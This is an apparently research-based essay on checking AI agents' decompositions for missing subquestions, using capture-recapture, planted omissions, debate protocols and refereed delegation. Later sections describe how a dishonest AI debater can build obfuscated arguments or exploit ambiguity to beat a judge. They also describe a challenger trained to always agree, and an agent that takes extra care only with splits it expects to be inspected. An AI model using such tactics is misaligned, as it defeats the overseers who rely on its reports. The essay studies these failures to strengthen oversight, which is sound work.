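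Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate each piece of a text to the others, because a gap, unlike an inserted line, contains no text to attend to. When the researchers marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average. Letting models reason at length before answering raised scores by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens (word fragments) per answer, when both versions of the document together averaged only 5,000. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for an auditor who suspects that a split lacks just one subquestion.

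These models came out in 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. A model that can run an ordinary file-comparison program doesn't need to notice the gaps itself. But such a program can't help an auditor, because nobody has a complete list of subquestions to compare the decomposition with.

The result with placeholders suggests that the company could make every migration agent fill in a standard form, with a field for anything that wrote to the old database after the snapshot. An agent that hadn't thought about late writes would leave the field empty, which is easy to see. But this works only for omissions that the form's designer anticipated.

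### Comparing two lists

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later making a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers adopted this method in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a document.

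The same calculation works for subquestions. Two auditors each decompose the top question about the migration from scratch, without seeing the agent's tree or each other's work. The first lists 12 needed subquestions and the second lists 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second auditor therefore found 8 of the first auditor's 12, or two thirds. If the second auditor also found two thirds of all the needed subquestions, those 10 are two thirds of the total, and the total is 15. In general, if the lists have n₁ and n₂ entries and share m, the estimated total is

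N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Together the auditors found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different subquestions, so about one is missing from both lists. They may also find the agent's omission by comparing the 14 with the agent's five questions.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If the lists shared 7 subquestions instead of 8, the estimate would be about 17, with two still missing. If they shared 9, it would be about 13, with almost none missing.

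The auditors also have to decide which entries count as the same. One auditor might ask whether anything wrote to the old database after the snapshot, and the other whether the old database was read-only during the copy. A reassuring answer to either question rules out late writes. If the auditors matched entries by wording, two complete lists could have no matches, and the formula would divide by zero. It is safer to match questions by the kind of loss they rule out. The auditors should also delete unnecessary questions, because one that appears on only one list makes the estimate too high.

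### Planting omissions

To measure an auditor's detection rate directly, someone can take, say, 20 splits that they have good reason to believe are complete, delete one needed subquestion from each, and mix them with other splits. The auditor doesn't know which splits have a deletion. If the auditor finds 16 of the 20 deletions, the measured detection rate is 80%. Software testers call this fault seeding when they plant bugs in a program for the same purpose.

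The engineer can use the rate to work out how far to trust an auditor's approval. Suppose that 30% of the agent's splits have an omission and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 splits, the auditor catches 24 of the 30 with an omission and approves the other 6 along with the 70 complete ones. So 6 of the 76 approved splits, or about 8%, are incomplete. That is much lower than 30%, but the auditor would still miss about nine omissions in the full tree of 156 splits.

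Twenty deletions don't measure the rate very precisely, since 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%.

A bigger problem is that people can only delete subquestions that somebody has already thought of. Most engineers would notice at once if the question about row counts were missing from the agent's list, but they could easily overlook the one about scheduled jobs, as the agent did. The 80% rate is therefore probably too high for real omissions. The company could get a more realistic rate by planting omissions based on causes of data loss that it discovered only after someone had approved a past migration.

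### The chance that the next subquestion is new

With many auditors, the Good-Turing estimate is another way to judge how much is missing. Suppose that ten auditors produce lists with 100 entries in total, and that five subquestions each appear on only one list. The estimated chance that the next entry is new is then 5/100, or 5%.

The reason is that an entry is new relative to the other 99 only if its subquestion appears nowhere else, which is true of five of the 100 entries. The denominator is the number of entries, not the number of different subquestions. If the ten lists contained 25 different subquestions, dividing by 25 would give 20%, which is far too high.

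An eleventh auditor who lists ten subquestions will add about half a new one on average, and the engineer can use that estimate to decide whether to pay for another auditor or stop.

But the missing subquestions can be important even when the chance of finding a new one is low. A subquestion that only one auditor in fifty would think of hardly affects the 5%, but it could be the one about the invoices. The estimate also applies only to auditors like those who have already made lists. Ten runs of one language model with the same instructions may produce ten nearly identical lists. Hardly any subquestion would then appear only once, and the estimate would be close to zero however much the model had overlooked.

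### Shared blind spots

The capture-recapture estimate assumes that the two auditors are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to find a subquestion because the first did. Suppose the question about the migration needs 20 subquestions. Five of them, including the one about scheduled jobs, concern what happened to the old database during the copy. Both auditors learned about migrations from guides that assume nobody uses the database while the copy is running, so neither thinks of any of the five. From the other 15, they find 12 and 10 as before, with 8 in common. The formula still gives a total of 15, with one missing, when six are missing, and the auditors can't detect the error from the lists alone.

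Less extreme cases also make the estimate too low. The correlation r between the two auditors is 1 if they always find and miss the same subquestions, and 0 if what one finds is unrelated to what the other finds. For a true total of N, it is

r = (mN − n₁n₂) / √(n₁n₂(N − n₁)(N − n₂)).

The same two lists are therefore compatible with very different totals:

| Correlation between the auditors | Subquestions needed | Missing from both lists |
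| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.41 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.52 | 25 | 11 |
| 0.58 | 30 | 16 |

Two auditors' findings can be correlated even if the auditors have nothing in common, because some subquestions are easier to think of than others. Both auditors tend to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones. For software inspections, *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends a model that allows for such differences, together with the jackknife estimator. With two auditors, the simplest form of this estimator takes the number of subquestions found and adds half the number that only one auditor found. Here that gives 14 + 6/2 = 17, which is better than 15 but still too low if the true number is 20.

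When software engineers have compared such estimates with the actual number of faults, the estimates have usually been too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the models underestimated substantially. Two auditors are too few by that standard. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* reports that the estimates are sometimes far too high or far too low.

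One possible remedy is to correct each estimate by how far earlier ones were off. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that filtering the data and applying a correction factor based on experience improved the estimates. But *A Comprehensive Evaluation* tried to calibrate its models with the errors from other inspections and found theoretical limits to this approach, which its data confirmed. A company that has audited only a few migrations would also have little data to calibrate with.

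If the auditors are language models, there is more reason to doubt their independence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models in another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

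Using models from different companies helps only a little. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, but only by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second, after allowing for other differences such as accuracy. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies, so a company that picks the two best models as auditors may be picking two that miss the same things. Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

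*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even stronger pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made no real difference.

Neither study measured omissions. Two models could make the same mistakes on exam questions and forecasts and still think of different subquestions. But if the correlation were as high for subquestions as it was for forecasts, capture-recapture would be useless, because the more alike two auditors are, the more complete their lists appear. For example, if they found 12 and 10 of the 20 needed subquestions, nearly all of the second auditor's 10 would also be on the first auditor's list. The formula would then give a total of about 12, all of them already found,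 when eight were missing.

The company can test for this by giving both auditors the same 20 splits with planted omissions. Suppose the first auditor misses 4 and the second misses 5. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 4 × 5 / 20 = 1 of the same omissions. If they both miss 3 of the same omissions, the correlation is about 0.58, and an overlap that large would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The test can still miss blind spots that the auditors share with the person who planted the omissions.

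Giving the auditors different information is likely to help more than giving them different models. One could work from the database's structure, and the other from the scheduler's timetable and a conversation with the people who run billing. The second auditor would see the two o'clock job from the start.

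## Checking a whole tree by following one branch

The database tree has 156 splits, and the engineer has time to inspect only some of them. Inspecting splits at random works well if many are incomplete, but poorly if only one is. The engineer can do much better with a *challenger*, usually another AI model, that is rewarded for exposing a flaw. The engineer then only has to check the place it points to.

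### Random samples

Suppose that exactly one of the 156 splits is incomplete. If the engineer inspects m different splits at random, the chance that the incomplete one is among them is m/156, so a 95% chance requires 149 inspections, seven fewer than checking every split.

Common faults are easier to find. If a share p of the splits is incomplete, a randomly drawn split is complete with probability 1 − p, and m draws are all complete with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance of finding at least one incomplete split is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^m.

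| Share of splits that are incomplete | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula allows the same split to be inspected more than once. In a small tree, avoiding repeats slightly reduces the number of inspections needed. If 16 of the 156 splits are incomplete, 26 inspections are enough, instead of the 28 given by the formula.

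Suppose the engineer has inspected n splits and found nothing wrong. The largest p that would produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n, a result called the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, who were reporting series of operations with no complications. A surgeon with 60 clean operations can rule out, with 95% confidence, only complication rates above 5%.

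For the engineer, 60 clean splits also give an upper limit of 5%, or about eight incomplete splits out of 156. The exact limit is six, because the engineer never inspects the same split twice. But a single incomplete split can make the top answer false, so this limit offers little reassurance. It falls to zero only after 149 clean inspections, which is nearly the whole tree.

The rule also assumes that the engineer recognises every incomplete split they inspect. If they catch only 80% of them, the limit after 60 clean inspections rises from 5% to 3/(0.8 × 60), or about 6%. If the engineer has never heard of scheduled jobs, no number of inspections will reveal that the tree overlooks them. The engineer must also choose the splits after the agent has finished the tree, or the agent could take special care with the ones it expects them to inspect.

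The upper limit is a worst case, so it makes a poor estimate. Suppose a new agent has had no faults in 40 inspections and an old one has had 4 in 100. A company that uses the upper limit of 7.5% for the new agent and the observed rate of 4% for the old one will reject the new agent, even though it has shown no faults. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule can make such comparisons incoherent, and that combining several of these limits compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also finds that such caution can backfire in later decisions, and recommends using everything already known about the risk.

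For ordinary computer programs, there are interactive methods the agent could use to prove to the engineer that all its answers are right. But *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation that consults a black box, such as human judgement. If the result depends on every one of the black box's answers, someone dealing with a single untrusted party has to check them all. The paper also shows that spot checks are enough when a small share of wrong answers can't change the result. That doesn't cover the database tree, where one no is enough to change the top answer.

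### Following the challenger

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI agents debate a question. Each agent gives an answer, and then they take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things, and that agent wins.

In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. Each statement attacks the previous one, and an agent that switches to Hawaii loses. The debate therefore follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments, without listing all the advantages of both places.

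A challenger can do the same in a decomposition tree. Suppose first that the tree omits no subquestion but one leaf is wrong. The agent has reported that no customers are missing from the new database, when forty are.

1. The agent answers yes to the top question and to the five questions below it. The challenger says that the answer about row counts is false.
2. The agent supports that answer with five more, one for each group of tables. The challenger picks the group that includes the customer table.
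3. The agent gives an answer for each table in the group. The challenger picks the customer table.
4. The agent supports its answer about the customer table with five leaves, one for each sales region. The challenger picks the northern region.

The engineer counts the northern customers in the snapshot and in the new database, finds that forty are missing and rejects the report. The challenger's four choices and the engineer's one verdict have replaced 625 checks. In general, if each question has q subquestions and the tree has d levels, d choices and one verdict replace q^d checks. A tree with five subquestions per question and ten levels has almost ten million leaves, and the challenger can reach any of them in ten choices.

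When a split is complete, true sub-answers lead to a true answer, so if an answer is false, at least one of its sub-answers is false too. If every split is complete, an honest challenger can therefore follow false answers down from any false answer to a false leaf. If all the agent's answers are true, every path ends at a true leaf and the challenger loses.

We can learn more about the tree by checking one branch chosen through debate than by checking a random sample of the same size, or even a much larger one. If a tree has one fault, a randomly chosen leaf is probably fine. The leaf at the end of a debate is the worst one that a motivated opponent could find, so if it is fine, the others probably are too. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching two professionals play one game of Go, where a spectator who couldn't judge a single move still learns something about who is better.

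Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they regard as an empirical question. It also requires the judge to accept that one refuted point is enough to lose. They worry that judges won't accept this if the losing side has also made another point that sounds convincing.

### Pointing to an omission

This protocol fails on the missing invoices. The top answer is false, but the five answers below it are all true, so every path the challenger can take ends at a true leaf. The agent wins even though the challenger was right. Training on such debates would reward agents for omissions.

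Including a sufficiency question in every split fixes this. The agent has to answer yes to that question too, and at the top of the database tree this sixth answer is false. The challenger picks it immediately and explains that a billing job wrote invoices to the old database at two in the morning. The engineer checks the scheduler's records and rejects the report after one choice and one verdict.

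The challenger also makes the engineer's question easier by narrowing it to one situation. Without help, the engineer has to consider every situation in which the five answers are yes and ask whether records could still be missing. If the agent replies that the company had suspended all jobs that night, the challenger can dispute that claim too, and they continue until they reach something the engineer can look up. The challenger can now point to 781 places instead of 625, but the longer list adds no work for the engineer.

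Irving and colleagues see a similar advantage over iterated amplification, in that debate can work even when there are too many possibly relevant subquestions for any person to come up with the right ones. The engineer only has to recognise that scheduled jobs matter once someone else mentions them.

But the challenger can only point out omissions it thinks of. Irving and colleagues want the two debaters to be about equally strong, so that neither can tell lies the other can't refute, and they suggest using the same model for both. This matches their strength but is a bad way to find omissions, because a copy of the agent is likely to share its blind spots. As with auditors, a challenger with different information would help more. Even a well-informed challenger can fail, since it may be sure that an argument is flawed but unable to locate the flaw.

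### What debate can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to show how far debate could expand the range of questions a judge can answer. They model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can answer questions in the class P. If one agent supplies a solution for the judge to check, the judge can answer questions in the larger class NP. Adding a second agent who replies to the first expands the range further, and so does each additional turn.

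If the number of turns can also grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play by the debaters produces the right answer.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. Bob disputes this, so Alice has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. If she gives the correct 41,538 for the lower half, she has to claim 36,961 for the upper half, which is one too many. Bob picks the upper half, Alice splits her count again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures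 add up and that one number is prime or not.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. An honest debater might need longer than the age of the universe to find the winning move. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

The splits in the prime example are also complete by construction. Every number in the range is in one half or the other, and the two counts add up to the total, so Bob never has to show that Alice forgot a kind of number. The theorem therefore doesn't help determine whether five English sentences cover everything that can go wrong in a migration. Irving and colleagues raise a related doubt about questions that require weighing several lines of evidence. Examining only one consideration works perfectly if the considerations combine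 by a simple operation such as addition, but it isn't clear that this works in general.

### Refereed delegation

Computer scientists have used a similar search to protect customers who rent computing power from providers they don't trust. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a scheme in which the customer gives the same program to several servers and is guaranteed to find the correct result if at least one is honest.

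Suppose two servers run the same program for a million steps and report different results. They started from the same state, so their records must first differ after some step. The customer asks both for the state after step 500,000, then searches the second half of the run if their answers match and the first half if they don't. After about 20 such questions, the customer has found a step where the servers agree on the state before it but not after it. The customer carries out that step and sees which server is wrong.

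A program's state can be very large, so the servers send short fingerprints of it. They compute the fingerprints with a collision-resistant hash function, which makes it practically impossible to find two states with the same fingerprint. Canetti and colleagues built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and found it practical on commercial cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also describes a single-round protocol for a narrower class of computations. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the approach from checking computations to judging the quality of AI models, again with two competing parties, one of which is honest.

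Refereed delegation wouldn't find the invoices. If two servers reran the copying program on the snapshot, their records would match at every step, because the program followed its instructions exactly. The mistake was assuming that a perfect copy of the snapshot meant the migration had lost nothing.

The protocol also does not fit human judgement directly, because it relies on every step having exactly one correct result that the customer can reproduce. Two honest parties may disagree about whether a contract clause is fair, or whether five subquestions are enough, so the first step on which they differ need not contain a mistake. The same person may even give different answers on different days.

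### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, bring human judgement into the computation as an "oracle", a black box that anyone can consult in one step but nobody can look inside. A task becomes a list of instructions, some of which require a question to the oracle. In the basic version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and the protocol has three steps:

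1. The first debater carries out the instructions and writes down every step, predicting what a person would say wherever the instructions call for human judgement.
2. The second debater points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

If the step is correct, the first debater wins. The judge's work therefore doesn't grow with the length of the task. The "doubly" in the name refers to a second reduction in work, for the honest debater. For a task of T steps, an honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a million steps, that is about 20 million, up to a constant factor, which is far less than the exponential amount of work that the 2018 theorem allows.

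Real people don't always give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version in which the oracle's answers are random. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and the instructions require leaving out studies with clear flaws. The first debater claims that 75% of people would call a particular study flawed, rather than that it is flawed. If the second debater objects, the judge asks a number of people and checks whether the share who call it flawed is close to 75%.

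The debaters then need a way to decide whether the study stays in. If the first debater could choose, it might steer the result through a long series of choices that are each plausible but together very unlikely. Irving and colleagues noticed this problem in 2018 but did not solve it. In the new protocol, each debater contributes a random number, and the sum of the two decides the outcome, so neither debater controls it.

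The random version also assumes that a small change in how people answer has only a limited effect on the final result. Formally, if the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ for some constant K. The number of questions put to people then grows with K² but not with the length of the task.

That number is "constant" only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the task, and it can still be enormous. With K = 1, the judge would have to collect about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step, according to the formula in the published protocol. Constants in such proofs are usually far from the best possible, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use different ones in a computer-checked version of the theorem.

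Their last result applies most directly to omissions. The first debater can propose a plan and a step-by-step argument that the plan is right, and the second debater can attack any step of either. For example, a migration agent would have to write down why its five questions are enough. That argument would include a line such as "nothing wrote to the old database after the snapshot", which the second debater could challenge.

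The theorem guarantees that the debate reaches the verdict a person would reach by checking the whole argument, with a small fraction of the effort. The debate doesn't correct mistakes that person would make. If they would have accepted "the snapshot is a full copy of the old database" without thinking about when the agent took the snapshot, the debate gives the same wrong verdict.

It also requires an argument that a person could check from beginning to end, which may be too long to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses AI systems that use patterns learned in training to solve a problem in a few steps, where a person would need a very long explanation. If an agent takes a thousand steps and each takes another thousand to explain to a person, explaining them all takes a million steps. Having the agent explain only one step, chosen by the challenger, would reduce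 the total to about two thousand, but this fails if neither side knows which step is wrong.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes/no function as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the debaters' messages together, to be sure of deciding correctly when one debater is honest.

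Their main tool applies to any function that a circuit can compute, meaning a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob writes down the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ s bits for a circuit of s gates, and then three more bits: Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs. The total is

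log₂ s + 3.

For a circuit of a million gates, the gate's number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in total. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit.

The other method is to walk through the circuit from the output to the inputs, as the challenger did in the database tree. The judge then reads at most one bit more than the circuit's depth, so this method suits shallow circuits. For the database tree, both methods give a bound of 13 bits. Combining five answers takes four two-input gates in three layers, so the whole tree needs 624 gates in 12 layers.

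The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions across all possible inputs. If the answer depends on each of the n input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so ℓ must be at least about log₂ n. Letting the judge choose positions at random and be wrong in up to a third of cases saves at most about three bits.

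The central theorem is that the functions a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits, meaning at most some constant times log n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of added advice, which can depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. To prove that these functions need so few bits, *Debate is efficient with your time* starts from the 2018 result, in which a polynomial-time judge reads a whole debate. Alice now also writes out the judge's computation gate by gate, and Bob points to a mistake in it, so the judge only has to check one gate instead of reading the debate. In theory, then, a judge who reads only a logarithmic number of bits can decide everything that debate can decide efficiently.

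The number of bits is a poor measure of human work, since one bit might record whether two row counts match and another whether a contract is fair, which could take a lawyer a week to decide. The theory also assumes the function is given and known to everyone. In the database case, this means assuming that the combination rules are correct and the tree already contains every needed question. The 13-bit bound therefore covers wrong answers but not omissions, unless the tree includes the sufficiency questions and the judge can answer them.

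### Who does the rest of the work

The judge needs to read only 23 bits about a million-gate circuit because Alice writes out a million values and Bob looks through them for a mistake. In the database tree, a challenger might have to examine all 781 answers before choosing one. At five minutes each, that would take the 65 hours the engineer wanted to save. Someone still has to do that work, and the hope is that a model can do it with much less effort.

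The theories make different assumptions about what the debaters can do. In the 2018 paper and in *Debate is efficient with your time*, the debaters can compute anything. The 2026 paper leaves open whether the small number of bits would still be enough if they couldn't, and whether debates between real language models come close to that number. Doubly-efficient debate limits the honest debater's computation but assumes that both debaters can predict human judgement perfectly, and it doesn't count those predictions as human work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems' abilities.

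They also describe how a company would use the debaters after training. No people would take part, even as judges, and the company would trust the first debater's answer unless the second one objected. Catching a wrong answer would therefore depend entirely on how good the second debater is. Similarly, Chen and colleagues think debate may be unrealistic because it needs two equally able models, at least one of which is truthful.

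### Learning to debate

The theorems show that an honest debater has a winning strategy. Another objection, from *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), is that this certifies single answers but ignores how a model would learn the strategy, even though researchers proposed debate as a way to train models.

In this model of training, a new question arrives in every round. A proposer answers it, a responder argues against the answer, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides, and they never see the true answer. A round counts as a mistake if the proposer's answer is wrong, whatever the verdict.

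One of their examples shows how training could go wrong. The proposer answers a single yes/no question and supports its answer with either a strong argument or a weak one. The judge always gives the true answer after the strong argument, but accepts whatever the responder says after the weak one. The proposer doesn't know which argument is which, so it picks an answer and an argument at random and changes them only after losing. With probability 1/4, it starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the responder then agrees, the proposer never loses and gives the same wrong answer forever. Over T rounds, the expected number of mistakes is at least T/4, while the proposer loses at most 1.5 debates on average.

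The usual training goal can't rule out a responder that always agrees, even though such a responder seems useless. The goal is to lose as few debates as possible in the worst case, where the proposer always has the right answer and the strong argument. The responder then loses every round whatever it does, so every strategy is equally good by this measure. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that the responder could have avoided. In the same example, the expected number of mistakes then falls to at most 1.5, however long the training lasts.

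In another of their examples, even this isn't enough. Opposing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate in finding out how the judge decides make at most one mistake. Wrong verdicts can also add many mistakes. If the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause on the order of k × d mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from k false ones, the long-run error rate approaches the share of false answers, but here it may stay well above the share of wrong verdicts.

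These small, constructed examples show that the theorems about winning strategies can't guarantee that debate training will succeed, though they don't show that it fails in practice. They also matter to an engineer who only wants to judge one report and isn't training anything, because a challenger that had learned to agree wouldn't point out the omission. The engineer can test for this with trees that have planted omissions before relying on the challenger's lack of objections.

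## Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

A challenger can follow false answers down to a false leaf only if it can tell, at every split, which sub-answer is false. Suppose the challenger has seen thousands of migrations and recognises this one as lossy, but can't tell which of the agent's answers is wrong. If one of the 625 leaves is false, the challenger has to guess among five branches at each of the four levels, so in 624 debates out of 625 it ends at a true leaf and loses. The engineer learns no more from such a debate than from checking a random leaf.

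An *obfuscated argument* has a flaw that neither the debater who made it nor the opponent can locate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that the opponent can then only guess. If neither debater can find a flaw in the other's argument, the judge has no basis for choosing between them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

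### Debates about physics

The problem came up when researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first experiments, from the second half of 2019. Two people who knew physics debated a question, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one, and a judge who knew little physics had to decide which answer was right. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the question is whether the water level goes down, stays the same or rises. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

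At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, and the debates didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. So the researchers introduced structured rounds, in which each debater makes an argument of two to four claims and objects to parts of the other's. One disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

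The shorter texts made it easier to exploit ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but the water doesn't spill over. If it includes the air, an increase would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent challenged.

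The remedy was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't choose a meaning to suit the later arguments. For human debates, where copying isn't possible, the researchers suggested asking a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

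A dishonest debater could also waste time by steering every round back to the same question. Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a little of their score each time they chose the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can expose it after a few choices and regain the lost points, while a dishonest debater facing a correct argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

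They also found that judges hired online were often inattentive, so they accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly. To ensure that the physics was still hard for the judges, they required them to have gotten at least one easy physics question wrong. In August 2020, Barnes advertised for people who were good at both physics and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters.

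All these rules assume that the honest debater knows where the flaw is. If the debater doesn't know, the payments make things worse, because the debater pays for guesses that usually miss the flaw.

Barnes had already run into this while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. The honest side argued that, without friction, both jets must reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and its jet therefore went farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but Barnes and colleagues wanted a debate to be decided by one very small claim, because a judge who doesn't know the subject can't weigh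 two large arguments against each other.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied. They drew up trees for wrong answers to three problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw apart from looking at every question in the tree, and at the early splits it was unclear which half contained it.

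They also wrote out parts of two trees for right answers, and these looked no better. One had about 30 questions when less than half of it was written. The largest gap between the two debaters' probabilities for any of its leaves was about 100% versus 96%, and a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. In the other tree, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular question.

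This evidence is suggestive but thin. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that the tactic works. They had written and reviewed a number of such arguments but hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) go further and take the experiments as a sign that debaters are likely to obfuscate in some settings. A few handmade argument trees can't establish that. But the problem also has mathematical versions, which don't depend on the quality of the physics debates.

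### Hiding a prime factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes, which they kept secret. A fast test can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater nevertheless says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors (other than itself) and, in an example from Barnes and Christiano, supports this with two claims:

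- It has no prime factor below X.
- It has no prime factor above X.

The debater picks X so that both claims seem equally likely. The challenger knows they can't both be true, but doesn't know which to attack. (As worded, the claims leave out X itself, but one division can check whether X is a factor.) If the challenger could tell, for any X, whether the first claim was false, it could find the smaller factor by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. About a thousand halvings would be enough, and no known method on ordinary computers can factor such numbers anywhere near that fast.

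The debater can also divide the range into many intervals at once and claim, with hardly any effort, that none contains a factor. At most two of these claims are false, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, so the challenger may have to search almost all the intervals.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater can present the fast test along with a proof that it works. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof has a mistake somewhere, but the honest one may be able to convince the judge that a mistake in such a proof would be much easier to find than a factor. The dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake is then good evidence that there is none. In the physics debates, the honest side had no such advantage.

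A debater can obfuscate without cryptography. In the earlier example of counting primes, Bob always knew which half of Alice's count was wrong. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly only in small blocks and must estimate larger ranges. Suppose there are 1,024 blocks and both debaters know the right total. Alice claims 8 too many and spreads the excess evenly, so each half is about 4 too high. Bob's estimates aren't precise enough to detect this, so he picks a half at random. The excess shrinks with each halving, and if the estimates are fairly good, only about 8 of the 1,024 blocks end up with a wrong count, so Bob has about a 1 in 128 chance of reaching one.

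### A tree with one false leaf

Barnes and Christiano describe a general way to build an obfuscated argument. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both claims the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has many false claims to build on.

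In formal logic, the debater can do this for any false statement F by picking a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, then claiming both A and "A implies F" (A ⇒ F). An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false if A is true, and true if A is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, but nobody knows which.

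To defend a claim G at any lower level, the debater picks another such statement, B, and makes two new claims:

- B ⇒ G
- (B ⇒ G) ⇒ G

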